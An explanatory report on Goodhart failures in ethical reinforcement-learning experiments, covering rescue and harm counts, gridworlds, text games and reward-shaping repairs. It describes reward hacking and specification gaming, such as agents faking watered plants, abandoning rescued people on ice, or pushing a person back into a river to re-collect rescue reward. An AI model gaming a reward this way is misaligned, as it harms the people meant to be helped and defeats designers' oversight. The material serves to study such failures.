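# Goodhart Failures of Rewards That Count Rescues and Harms in Ethical Reinforcement Learning Experiments

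## Background: agents, rewards and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the designers assign to events. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. Researchers in machine ethics, which studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically, use it to test whether an agent can learn to behave well. They place the agent in a small artificial world, reward or penalize morally significant events, and observe what it does.

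Some of these experiments use a counted-outcome reward, which adds a fixed amount each time the software registers a defined good or bad event, such as a rescue or an injury. Counts are easy to program and check, but an agent that maximizes a count may find ways to raise it without helping anyone. This report covers those cases.

Reinforcement learning studies in machine ethics often use the reward function to express ethical values. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) searched seven databases for work published before January 2024 and sorted the studies by which part of the learning system they changed. Twenty-two changed the reward function and eight changed the agent's rule for choosing actions, with three studies doing both. Most of the studies did not spell out the ethics they meant to implement, and in those studies the reward function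 may be the only exact statement of what the designers value.

### A small rescue grid

In a simple example, an agent stands in the first of four cells in a row, and a person is struggling in the water in the fourth. The *state* is everything the agent needs to know about the situation, which here is its own position and whether the person is still in the water. An *action* is a move left or right. The agent loses 1 point for each step, which discourages delay. Entering the fourth cell pulls the person out, which earns the agent 10 points and ends the episode (one run of the task).

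A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy here is plainly to move right in every cell. It produces rewards of −1, −1 and then 9, since the last step costs 1 point and earns 10. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with less weight on later ones. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a reward loses for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the three-step return is

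−1 + (0.9 × −1) + (0.9² × 9) = −1 − 0.9 + 7.29 = 5.39.

An agent that steps right, steps back and then goes to the person needs five steps, and its return falls to about 2.47. Both policies save the person, but the direct one has the higher return, so training favours it.

The agent starts without any of this information. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps a table with an estimate of the return that will follow each pair of state and action. At first the agent moves more or less at random. After each step it moves the estimate for the action it just took slightly towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Over many episodes, the 10 points at the end of the row raise the estimates for the cells leading up to it. Larger problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network supplies the estimates instead.

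Nothing in this procedure refers to drowning. The agent would learn the same route if the 10 points came from a coin in the fourth cell. "Rescue" is the designers' name for an event in the code, and it is up to them to make the event fit the name.

### Gridworlds and text games

The row of cells is a very small *gridworld*, a grid on which the agent occupies one cell at a time and can affect only what is in that cell or next to it. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at the AI company DeepMind introduced a widely used set of them. The grids are at most ten cells by ten, the agent has four possible moves, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The researchers kept the worlds simple so that learning would be easy and few other factors could confound the result. They also proposed the grids as a minimal check, reasoning that an algorithm that misbehaves in a simple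 setting is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one.

Simulated worlds also suit ethics research because the experimenter wrote the whole world, so the software can log every event in it. Researchers can inspect the policy too. A ten-by-ten grid with one person who is either in the water or out of it has at most 200 states, and a researcher can print the agent's chosen move in each state, which nobody can do for a human rescuer or a robot on a real beach.

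The moral content of these worlds varies. Vishwanath and colleagues found foraging games in which agents could share resources or steal them, a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counted as wrong, and a "public civility game" in which an agent had to take rubbish to a bin and not throw it at others. The philosopher Julia Haas has argued for gridworlds as models of moral learning, and *Passing the Moral Turing Test* describes one in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. Few teams test their agents in one another's worlds. Vishwanath and colleagues point out that researchers have generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics built in, which is a low bar. *MoralityGym* (2026), part of continuing work on common tests, scores agents on how well they keep to a ranked set of moral norms and whether they finish the task.

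Text games offer richer situations. The player reads a description of the current situation, responds with an action in words, and reads what happens next, until the game ends (*Baselines for Reinforcement Learning in Text Games*, 2018). In some games the player types freely, and in others the player picks from a list. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used text games in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* because they thought gridworlds too thin in meaning to show the breadth of human values. They took 25 commercial text adventures from Infocom and had students mark the morally significant lines in the source code, which took six months. When an agent steals or kills in one of these games, the software records it. A later and larger collection, MACHIAVELLI, has 134 games and more than 572,000 scenarios, with labels for conduct such as deception and killing (*Aligning Machiavellian Agents*,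 2025).

A researcher can still log every labelled event in a text game, but these games are so rich that printing the agent's choice in every possible situation is unrealistic. The evidence is therefore a set of transcripts and totals, and the agent may behave unexpectedly in situations that no transcript covers.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials start relying on it to steer the economy. The best-known version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the problem more exactly as one in which someone can act only on a proxy for their goal, and optimizing the proxy destroys its statistical relationship to the goal.

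A rescue count can fail in the same way. Suppose four people have fallen through the ice of a lake, and the agent has twelve steps. Reaching a person and pulling them out takes three steps, and carrying them to a heated hut takes three more. Anyone left in the water or out on the ice will die of cold. The *detector*, the code that counts rescues, records one when a person leaves the water. As before, the agent gains 10 points for each rescue and loses 1 for each step.

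An agent that takes each person to the hut has time for two people. It earns 20 points and loses 12 for its steps, for a total of 8. An agent that pulls people out and leaves them on the ice has time for all four and totals 28, even though all four die.

Even careful designers could choose such a reward. If they had studied human rescue crews, who carry everyone to shelter as a matter of course, they would have found that the number of people pulled from the water matched the number of survivors perfectly. That match depended on the crews taking people to shelter, which the reward does not require. Once an agent searches for whatever raises the count, the correlation disappears.

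Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that can produce this kind of break:

- **Regressional:** the proxy contains noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. A team that keeps whichever of fifty trained agents made the most rescues in a short test will partly be choosing the luckiest.
- **Extremal:** very high scores occur only in circumstances unlike those in which the proxy was a good guide.
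- **Causal:** the act of pushing on the measure breaks its connection with the goal.
- **Adversarial:** another party, with aims of its own, exploits the measure.

The lake is perhaps closest to their best-known illustration, a story about colonial India in which the British authorities supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The bounty is a counted-outcome reward. The comparison is imperfect because the breeders wanted money and knew they were defeating the scheme, whereas the agent on the lake has no aim beyond the reward and need not represent the designers' purpose. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law from a more damaging strong form, in which higher scores near the top of the range go with worse results, as on the lake.

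### Observed reward and hidden performance

To say that the count went wrong on the lake, we need a second number to compare it with, in this case the number of survivors. Leike and colleagues built their test suite on such pairs of numbers. Each gridworld has a reward function, R, which the agent receives and learns to maximize, and a performance function, R*, which scores what the designers wanted and which the agent never sees. In plain terms, these are the *observed reward* and the *hidden performance*. A *Goodhart failure* is a case in which increasing the observed reward leaves hidden performance lower than it could have been.

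In one of Leike and colleagues' grids, a garden, the agent is supposed to water tomato plants by walking over them before they dry out. At each step, it is rewarded for the number of plants that appear watered, while a hidden performance measure counts the plants that actually are. If the agent steps into a cell containing a bucket, every plant looks watered to it, but the plants' actual condition doesn't change. They trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both collected high reward from the bucket while the tomatoes went dry. Observed reward also diverged from hidden performance in three more of the grids, including a boat race in which the agent moved back and forth over one tile and never finished a lap.

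Hidden performance in these grids measures task success as well as safety, so an agent that does nothing, and is therefore perfectly safe, can score below one that reaches the goal unsafely. This matters for rescue experiments because, if the designers of the lake had scored only the harm that the agent itself caused, the best agent would have been one that never left its starting cell.

The test can seem unfair because it scores the agent against a standard that the agent was never shown. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the choice. Real-world designers will also write rewards that omit things they care about, and the test is meant to show what happens when an agent maximizes such a reward without restriction. This defence seems sound as long as a low score is read as a finding about the reward and the method together, and not as a sign of bad character in the agent.

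A more serious limitation is that somebody has to write R* by hand. Leike and colleagues tailored each performance function to a single grid and warned that it might not carry over to other instances of the same problem. Text games have a similar setup. The game's points are the observed reward, and the annotators' moral labels, which Hendrycks and colleagues reserved for evaluation, serve as the hidden performance measure. In either setting, a harm that the designers left out of both the reward and the performance measure will not show up as a failure.

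### Wrong rewards, poor learning and short views

A bad reward can make an agent leave people to drown, but two other faults can produce much the same behaviour, and the three need different repairs.

In the lake example, the agent learned as it should, but the reward it was maximizing was wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and attributes this behaviour to the task specification rather than a flaw in the algorithm. In one of its examples, a robot arm was meant to stack a red block on a blue one, but the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the red block upside down. The sign of a wrong reward is high observed reward alongside low hidden performance.

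Sometimes the reward is right but the agent has learned it badly. In another of the DeepMind grids, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a lake of lava, and the observed reward is identical to the hidden performance score. After a million training steps, Leike and colleagues moved the bridge over the lava by one cell and tested the agents again. Reaching the goal was worth 50 points, but Rainbow averaged −72.5 per episode and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. Reward and performance were both low, and an agent that learned better would score higher on both, so training at least pushes in the right direction. Training does not tend to correct a wrong reward, because the agent gains nothing by fixing it.

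The remaining fault is a discount factor that is too low, which can make an agent fail even when its reward is correct. In the earlier row of cells, suppose that one person is in the water one step to the agent's left and three people are on a raft three steps to its right. The agent has time for only one trip, so the episode ends with the first rescue. The reward is 10 points for each person saved, minus 1 per step, and the designers want as many people saved as possible. The discounted return is 9 for going left and −1 − γ + 29γ² for going right, where γ is the discount factor. Going right therefore returns 21.59 when γ is 0.9 but only 5.75 when γ is 0.5. The agent with the lower discount factor will save one person and abandon three, although its reward values all four equally. The agent prefers going left when γ is below about 0.6.

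In the raft example, the remedy is to raise the agent's discount factor so that it gives more weight to later rewards, though someone who saw only the behaviour might conclude that the reward undervalues the people on the raft and start editing it. Raising the discount factor would not help on the frozen lake, because the agent that abandons people on the ice has made at least as many rescues as the other agent at every step and earns a higher return at any discount factor above zero. Leike and colleagues separated the effects of discounting from faults in the reward by applying no discount in their environments. Their agents did train with a discount factor of 0.99, for technical reasons, but at that setting a reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37 per cent of its weight.

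An agent can also seem to prefer quick reward because of a flaw in how it learns. In one of the DeepMind grids, the agent can walk to a gold coin worth 50 points, and on the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5. After the drink, nine in ten of its moves are random, and it takes far longer to reach the gold. Rainbow learned to drink because it used Q-learning, which values each state as if the agent will act perfectly from then on, so its estimates left out the effect of the random moves. When Leike and colleagues substituted Sarsa, an update rule that learns from the moves the agent actually makes, the agent walked around the flask with its discount factor unchanged.

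## How experiments turn a rescue or a harm into a number

Designers write a reward down, so a careful reader can often find the fault in a wrong one before any training starts. Many designers begin from the same idea. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe it as treating moral good and evil as further goals, which a designer can put in a separate reward function or add to the reward for the task. They call this sensible but very general. A team that has decided to reward rescues or penalize harms still has to settle:

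- which event the detector registers, such as a person leaving the water or a person reaching shelter
- whether the same person can trigger it again
- whether the agent pays for having put the person in danger
- how much a rescue is worth compared with an injury, a delay or the task itself
- what the state contains, since the agent can respond only to differences that show up there
- what ends the episode.

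These choices affect one another. A rescue that could in principle count many times will count only once if it ends the episode.

### The event that counts

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) place a robot in one corner of a room divided into a 10-by-10 grid, and some milk in the opposite corner. Sixteen babies occupy other cells, and five of them are crying. The robot earns 20 for getting the milk and loses 1 for any other move. Wu and Lin call this reward defective because it ignores the babies. They wanted to see whether the robot could learn from another source how to treat them. The shortest trip takes 18 moves, and 48,620 routes are that short, so a considerate route need not take longer.

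The robot can act on a baby only by moving into its cell. This move counts as comforting the baby if it is crying and as hurting it if it is quiet.

In their two driving tasks, the agent drives a car that is faster than the rest of the traffic, and at each step it keeps straight or moves one lane to the left or right. A collision gives a reward of −20 and driving straight gives 0.5. In *Driving and Avoiding*, badly wounded cats lie in some of the lanes and the car should go round them. In *Driving and Rescuing*, elderly people with dementia are stuck in the traffic and the car should pick them up. For simplicity, Wu and Lin counted a person as rescued when the car drove through that person's position, and the pick-up took no time. The same event therefore counts as running over a cat in one task and saving a person in the other. This is harmless in the simulation, but the rescue total measures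 how often the car drove into cells occupied by people, and a policy that scored well on it would run people over in a real car.

A detector can also compare the world before and after a step. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a grid in which an agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People walk about, sometimes fall into the river, and drown after a set number of steps unless the agent pulls them out. The agent receives the rescue reward when somebody was in the water before the step and nobody is in it afterward. If two people are in the river, the agent earns nothing for pulling out the first until the second is out as well.

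The formula for this reward has no term for the agent, so the agent receives the reward whenever the river is empty, whatever the cause. If the program removed drowned people from the water, the agent would receive the rescue reward for a death. Whether this can happen depends on where the code puts a drowned person, which the formula does not specify.

Designers also have to decide whether a rescue counts if the rescuer dies. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) describe a robot that must fetch a valuable object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the short route goes through it and the robot burns with probability 0.7. The long route is safe for the robot, but the object burns with probability 0.05. Saving the object earns 10 by the short route and 6 by the long one, and losing it subtracts 10. Losing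 the robot subtracts 5 if its owner cares more about the object, and 20 if the owner cares more about the robot. The robot does not know which the owner cares about more, but it can ask, which subtracts 0.5.

Abel and colleagues calculated the value of each policy for this problem instead of training an agent, and concluded that in a fire the robot should ask first. They value the short route at −11 if the owner prefers the robot and 6.5 if the owner prefers the object, but they seem to define a rescue differently in the two calculations. The first is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10, so the object is saved only if the robot survives, while the second is 0.7 × (−5) + 10, so the object is saved whatever happens to the robot.

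The advice to ask first depends on which of these two rules defines "saved". The paper's figure for the long route, 5.7, leaves out the penalty for a lost object; with the penalty it is 5.2. If the object burns with the robot, the short route is worth −18 or −7.5, depending on the owner, so the long route is always better and the robot has no reason to ask. If the object survives when the robot burns, the short route is worth −4 or 6.5. A robot that thinks the two preferences equally likely then gets 5.35 on average by asking and acting on the answer, slightly more than the 5.2 from always taking the long route (ignoring discounting).

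### Repeat payments and what the state contains

In the milk grid, the state is the robot's position and nothing else. A robot standing in a given cell has the same information whether it has comforted all five crying babies or none of them, so it cannot learn to visit a baby only if it has not been there already. If Wu and Lin had simply paid a fixed bonus for entering a crying baby's cell, the robot would have collected it on every visit, and a later visit would have looked exactly like the first. (The next section takes up the loops that this invites.)

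They used a different bonus, based on a comparison with human behaviour. Their method is a form of *reward shaping*, which adds extra reward to the task reward in order to guide the agent. It starts from a record of what people do in each state, and turns this into a probability for each action. It does the same with the agent's current estimates, giving higher probabilities to the actions that the agent rates more highly. It then measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

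D = the sum, over all actions, of P(agent) × ln[P(agent) / P(human)]

D is zero when the agent and the humans behave alike in that state, and grows as they diverge. The extra reward for taking action *a* is

- −c₁ × D, if the agent favours *a* more than humans do and humans hardly ever choose it
- +c₂ × D, if the agent favours *a* less than humans do and humans nearly always choose it
- 0 in all other cases.

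The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the penalty and the bonus, and two thresholds define "hardly ever" and "nearly always". The method is meant to pick out actions that almost everyone avoids or almost everyone takes, whatever their errand, and to treat those as matters of ethics.

The bonus shrinks as the robot learns. Suppose that humans next to a crying baby step towards it with probability 0.95 and divide the other 0.05 equally among the three remaining moves. A robot that still chooses all four moves equally often gets a bonus of about 1.70 × c₂ for stepping towards the baby. Once it takes that step with probability 0.9, the bonus falls to about 0.02 × c₂, and at 0.95 it disappears. This limits how much the robot can collect from one baby, but the limit doesn't depend on whether the baby is still crying. If the robot's probability of taking the step later drops below the human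 level, the bonus comes back, even for a baby that it comforted long ago.

Wu and Lin simulated the "humans" in these experiments with a random walk that, with probability 0.95, avoided quiet babies and went to crying ones nearby. Compared with a robot trained on the task reward alone, the shaped robot hurt fewer babies, helped more, and learned the route about as quickly. It also helped more babies than the simulated humans did. Wu and Lin credit this to reinforcement learning, which produces more thorough plans by passing rewards back along the route. That is plausible, since a random walk reaches a baby only by luck. But they do not state whether a second visit to the same baby adds to the total, which makes the comparison with humans hard to interpret.

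In the driving tasks, shaping greatly reduced the number of cats hit without significantly changing collisions or reward. It also increased the number of people rescued but slightly lowered the task reward.

Another way to prevent repeated rewards for the same rescue is to change the environment once it happens. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) does this in Delivery, a 16-by-16 grid with parcels to deliver to 12 addresses, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and 8 vases that break if the agent steps on them. When the agent helps someone, that person's cell becomes empty, so the agent cannot help the same person twice. The agent observes the grid as a stack of maps, one for each type of object, so it can see who still needs help.

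The state in Dargasz's bridge environment includes everyone's position, which shows who is in the water. In the experiments, Dargasz hid how long each person had left before drowning, to make conditions more realistic. A rule-based judge in the same program requires the agent to rescue whoever fell in first before anyone else. An agent that sees only current positions cannot reliably do this, however well it learns, because they do not show who fell in first.

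In *MoralityGym*, whether a second injury adds to the penalty depends on the type of norm. The 98 scenarios are variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill people unless someone intervenes, often by harming another person. *MoralityGym* penalizes breaking a norm about events, such as "do not push anyone", only once per episode. For norms about the amount of harm, the penalty is proportional to the number of people harmed, so harming three people out of a possible five incurs three-fifths of the norm's weight. A second push therefore adds nothing to the penalty for pushing, but a death that it causes still adds to the penalty for harm.

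Even here the count is not entirely clear, because the printed formula adds the current amount of harm at every time step. If that amount is a running total, the formula counts the same three people again at each later step, whereas the accompanying example counts them once.

### Paying for the emergency

An agent rewarded only for rescues can gain from other people's danger. This matters little when the danger is already there at the start of the episode, as with the crying babies, because the agent cannot add to it. On Dargasz's bridge, the agent can add to the danger by colliding with people, which may push them into the river.

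The thesis first sketches a single reward covering everything, in which the agent gains 1 when everyone is out of the water and loses 1 for pushing someone in. Pushing a person in and then rescuing them gives a total reward of zero, or slightly less once the later reward is discounted. If the agent gained 3 for the rescue and still lost 1 for the push, the same sequence would give a positive total as long as the rescue was quick. The agent loses nothing when someone falls in by accident, so the reward distinguishes between emergencies the agent caused and those it found. Whether the agent benefits from causing one depends on the two numbers, both of which the user can change in the software.

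In the working prototype, Dargasz kept these parts separate. One neural network learns to rescue people, and its reward does not penalize pushing them into the water. Training episodes for this network end when everyone is out of the water, which prevents it from earning a second rescue reward. But when the river is empty, an agent that followed this network alone could still earn the first reward sooner by knocking somebody in than by waiting for an accident.

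The complete agent has two safeguards. It uses the rescue network only when it recognizes a duty to rescue, and a second network predicts which moves might push someone off the bridge so that a filter can block them. The filter is an example of *policy shaping*, which changes the agent's choice of actions without changing the reward. However, Dargasz taught the agent to put rescuing first when it conflicts with the duty not to push anyone off the bridge. The agent may then push one person into the river on its way to rescue another, and the rescue reward penalizes it only for the delay.

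*MoralityGym* distinguishes *outcome norms*, such as "humans should not be harmed", which apply whoever is responsible, from *causal norms*, which apply only when the agent's own action caused the harm. In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can pull a lever to divert it towards three others, or push a bystander onto the track, which stops the trolley but kills the bystander. The push is the best choice under a norm that only counts deaths, but it is also the only choice that a norm against causing harm in person penalizes.

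### What a rescue is worth

When both of those norms apply, their weights determine which takes priority. *MoralityGym* gives the lowest-ranked norm a weight of 1. For each higher norm, it adds 1 to the sum of all the weights below it and divides the result by the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designers consider meaningful. With that difference set at 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and a third norm above them would have a weight of 20,200. The weights grow this quickly so that even a tiny improvement on a higher norm outweighs everything below it.

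In the lever-or-push scenario, if avoiding personal harm ranks above reducing deaths, doing nothing has a cost of 1, pulling the lever 0.6 and pushing the bystander 200.2, so the agent should pull the lever and let three people die. If the ranking is reversed and the number of deaths from each action stays the same, the costs are 200, 120 and 41, so the agent should push the bystander.

Weights can also come from feedback. Peschl and colleagues placed an agent and six lost people in another grid, Emergency, which has 36 cells. The agent has 75 steps and receives 0.1 for each step it spends in the corner with a fire extinguisher. This is a *state-based reward*, which depends on the current state at each step, while an *event count* gives a reward when something happens. The extinguisher reward does not reward helping people, so the researchers added a second reward in two stages.

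They first trained another agent to save as many people as possible and recorded 50 of its runs. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain this behaviour, and had to decide how much this second reward should count relative to the first. During training, a program standing in for a human expert made 25 comparisons, each between two of the agent's runs. It preferred the run in which more people were saved, and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. The agent adjusted the weights of the two rewards to fit these preferences.

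On average, it saved 5.76 of the six people and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. An older method, which learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons, saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps there.

The expert's rule always puts people first, whereas the agent maximizes a weighted sum. The agent will follow the rule only if a rescue earns more points than it could earn by using the extinguisher in the same time. If reaching the last person takes the agent away from the corner for 12 steps, it gives up 1.2 points, so it would leave that person behind if a rescue were worth only 1 point. The comparisons spare the designers from working out such figures, but they do not make the inferred reward reliable in general. Peschl and colleagues found that performance fell when they optimized an inferred reward again from the start, and they suspect that such a reward is tied to the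 situations that came up while the method was learning it.

In Delivery, Peschl and colleagues specified a target ratio of parcels delivered to people helped to tiles cleaned, and the program acting as the expert chose whichever run came closer to it. With a target of 1:3:1, it would choose a run with one delivery, three people helped and one clean tile over a run with five deliveries, ten people helped and five clean tiles, because the second ratio is 1:2:1. On its own, the ratio would be a poor measure of how much good the agent did, because it ignores totals. The damage is limited because the comparisons only set the weights, and with the weights fixed the agent still earns more reward by doing more.

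Most designers choose the numbers by trial and error. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, tested how much this matters. In one of their grids, a drone chooses a route for dropping emergency aid over a disaster area. They set the reward by hand in five ways, giving between 10 and 100 for reaching a badly affected "hotspot" and up to 100 for reaching the destination, and tried each version on five maps. The amount of predicted damage the drone relieved varied considerably with the numbers chosen, especially on one map.

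Researchers compared hand-set rewards with one based on published formulas that predict deaths, people affected and financial losses. On four of the five maps, agents trained with the formula-based reward relieved more total damage than agents trained with hand-set rewards did on average, although the best hand-set version did better on some maps. In a second task, a drone crossing a game reserve disturbed no wildlife on any map when its reward came from an ecological model, while drones with hand-set penalties often disturbed animals. In a third task, delivering a defibrillator, a simple penalty for each step worked as well as the model-based reward. One programmer chose all the hand-set values, so the experiments cannot show how much results would differ between programmers.

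Even with the formulas, Rigley and colleagues had to choose how to count. They shifted the values for the disaster area down so that none was above zero, to keep the drone from circling over the neediest cells. After the shift, every extra cell on the route lowers the drone's total reward or, at best, leaves it unchanged, but it raises their measure of total damage relieved. The drone is therefore rewarded for short routes even though long ones score better on the measure. This mismatch may explain some of the cases in which a hand-set reward did better.

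### The end of the episode

Rescues and harms are counted only until an episode ends, so an agent that can choose when to end it may be able to avoid a penalty. Suppose a trolley is four steps away from a group of people and the agent is two steps from its goal. If reaching the goal ended the episode, the agent could finish before anyone died, and the deaths would not be counted. *MoralityGym* prevents this by continuing the episode after the agent reaches its goal, until every trolley has stopped or time runs out. The agent can no longer act during this period, but deaths still count, and it loses 100 points if a trolley hits it.

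In Emergency, the agent can earn more reward after the last rescue by spending its remaining steps at the extinguisher, which gives it a reason to rescue people quickly. In Delivery, no agent could realistically deal with all 36 addresses, people and tiles within the 50-step limit. Peschl and colleagues designed it this way to force the agent to make trade-offs. A low number of people helped in Delivery can therefore reflect the time limit and the chosen weights as much as any failure to learn.

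### Training on the count, reporting it and attacking it

Dargasz's rescue network trains directly on a reward for rescues. Peschl and colleagues used the number of people saved to train the agent that supplied the demonstrations, so the count affects the final agent only through the inferred reward and the comparisons. Rigley and colleagues trained on hotspots, wildlife disturbance or delay, depending on the task.

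Wu and Lin plotted the number of babies helped or hurt but did not include it in the reward. The robot therefore had no direct incentive to inflate the count, which makes it a better measure of hidden performance than if the robot had been trained on it. The same is true of the numbers of cats hit and elderly people rescued.

*MoralityGym* includes both arrangements. One agent trains only on the task reward, which gives 100 for reaching the goal and subtracts a little for each step. Another trains on the task reward minus 50 times the moral cost, and two more are trained to maximize the task reward while keeping the moral cost at zero. In the standard lever scenario, the task-only agent had a moral score of 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.935 for the agent penalized for moral costs and 0.297 for one that moved at random. The task-only agent probably did worse than chance because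 a random agent sometimes pulls the lever by accident, while an agent trained to reach its goal quickly gains nothing by going near it.

The moral score tests the task-only agent on behaviour that its reward ignored. It is a weaker test of the agents trained on the moral cost, because the cost and the score come from the same list of norms. A high score shows that these agents learned to satisfy the norms as written, but it cannot reveal harms that the norms omit.

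Wu and Lin, Peschl and colleagues and the *MoralityGym* team report no deliberate search for ways to raise a rescue count without helping anyone. Rigley and colleagues anticipated one exploit, the circling drone, and changed the reward to prevent it. Peschl and colleagues came closest to an attack, but they targeted the feedback. They inferred two rewards from demonstrators who both avoided vases, then gave the agent 25 comparisons that always favoured the run with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. The comparisons could change only the weight on each reward, and neither weight could fall below zero, so no set of answers could combine two rewards that discouraged breaking vases into one that encouraged it. Peschl and colleagues point out that this protection holds only if every inferred reward leads to safe behaviour.

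## Counting the same rescue twice

An agent rewarded for every rescue can collect more reward by rescuing the same person repeatedly, if that person can get back into danger between rescues. A hypothetical example shows how large the gain can be.

Suppose a person is in a river and the agent is on the bank. While the person is in the water, the agent can pull them out or wait. While the person is on the bank, the agent can wait or push them back in. Every action takes one step, nobody drowns or falls in by accident, and the episode never ends. The agent earns 1 point each time the person comes out of the water and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9.

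An agent that pulls the person out and then leaves them alone has a return of 1. An agent that keeps pulling the person out and pushing them back earns a point on every second step, so its return is

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

No policy produces rescues more often, so the loop is the best policy under this reward, even though the person spends every other step in the water. An agent that explores at random will eventually push the person in, and its value estimate for pushing will then include the rescue that follows. Raising the discount factor, which fixed the short-sighted agent in the raft example, makes this agent worse. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loop returns about 50, while the single rescue still returns 1.

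### A penalty for pushing

The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty *p* for each push. The loop then returns (1 − 0.9*p*) / (1 − 0.81), which is greater than the single rescue's return of 1 whenever *p* is below 0.9. This is the threshold because, once the person is safely on the bank, a push subtracts *p* immediately and makes possible a rescue one step later, whose discounted reward is 0.9. With a penalty of 0.5, the loop returns 2.89, nearly three times as much as the single rescue.

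The threshold depends on details the designer may not have considered. If the rescue came five steps after the push, a penalty of 0.6 would be enough, because a point five steps away is worth 0.59. The same penalty would fail on a map where the agent could reach the person sooner. If one push could knock two people into the water, and each rescue earned a point, the penalty would have to double. If the penalty for each person pushed equals the reward for each person rescued, it is safe at any discount factor below 1, because the reward always comes later than the penalty.

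Even a huge penalty for pushing doesn't discourage the agent from allowing accidents. Suppose people sometimes slip into the river through a gap in a railing, and the agent could close the gap. Each accident lets the agent earn 1 point for a rescue without any penalty, so it scores higher by leaving the gap open. Dargasz's sketch of a single reward for the bridge has the same weakness, since it penalizes only pushes.

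### Rewards for the number of people safe

A designer can reward the change in the number of people who are safe, which removes the need to ask how the person got into the water. The agent gains 1 point when that number rises by one and loses 1 point when it falls by one, whatever the cause. A single rescue still returns 1, but the loop returns 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or 1 / 1.9 ≈ 0.53, so the agent does better to stop after one rescue. It also has a reason to close the gap in the railing, because it loses 1 point for an accident and even an immediate rescue recovers only 0.9.

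The designer could instead use a state-based reward that gives the agent 1 point per step for each person who is safe. The return from rescuing the person and stopping then rises to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, while the loop still returns 5.26.

These two rewards are closer than they look. If N₀ is the number of people safe at the start and Nₜ the number safe after *t* steps, the discounted sum of the changes is

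Σ γᵗ(Nₜ₊₁ − Nₜ) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗNₜ₊₁ − N₀.

The sum on the right is the return from the per-step reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from rewarding changes is therefore a tenth of the return from rewarding each safe step, minus a constant that the agent cannot affect. In an episode that never ends, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A designer who switches from rewarding changes to rewarding each safe step still has to rescale the rest of the reward, or rescues will count for ten times as much relative to the agent's other tasks.

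The two rewards can favor different behavior when the episode has a fixed end. Without discounting, the changes in the number of people safe add up to the number safe at the end minus the number safe at the start. That total is the same however often the agent pushes people in, as long as they are all out by the last step. The per-step reward still counts every step that somebody spends in the water.

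A third possibility is to reward only the first rescue of each person, as in Peschl and colleagues' Delivery grid. In the river, the loop and the single rescue would then both return 1. The agent would neither gain nor lose by pushing the person back, and it would have no reason to help if the person later slipped in by accident.

### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has a standard protection against loops of this kind, called *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which usually expresses how close that state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

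F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the theory behind this method, which grew out of a failure that Randløv and Alstrøm described in 1998. They rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal, and it rode in circles to collect the reward. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F to a task's reward does not change the task's best policy, as long as the potential stays fixed during training and some standard assumptions hold.

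The proof shows that the extra rewards from successive steps partly cancel. The first step contributes γΦ(*s₁*) − Φ(*s₀*). The second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(*s₂*) − γΦ(*s₁*), so the two terms in Φ(*s₁*) cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s₀*) is left, where *s*ₜ is the last state. In a very long episode, the first term shrinks towards zero. Every policy then receives the same total extra reward, −Φ(*s₀*), so the extra reward cannot make one policy better than another.

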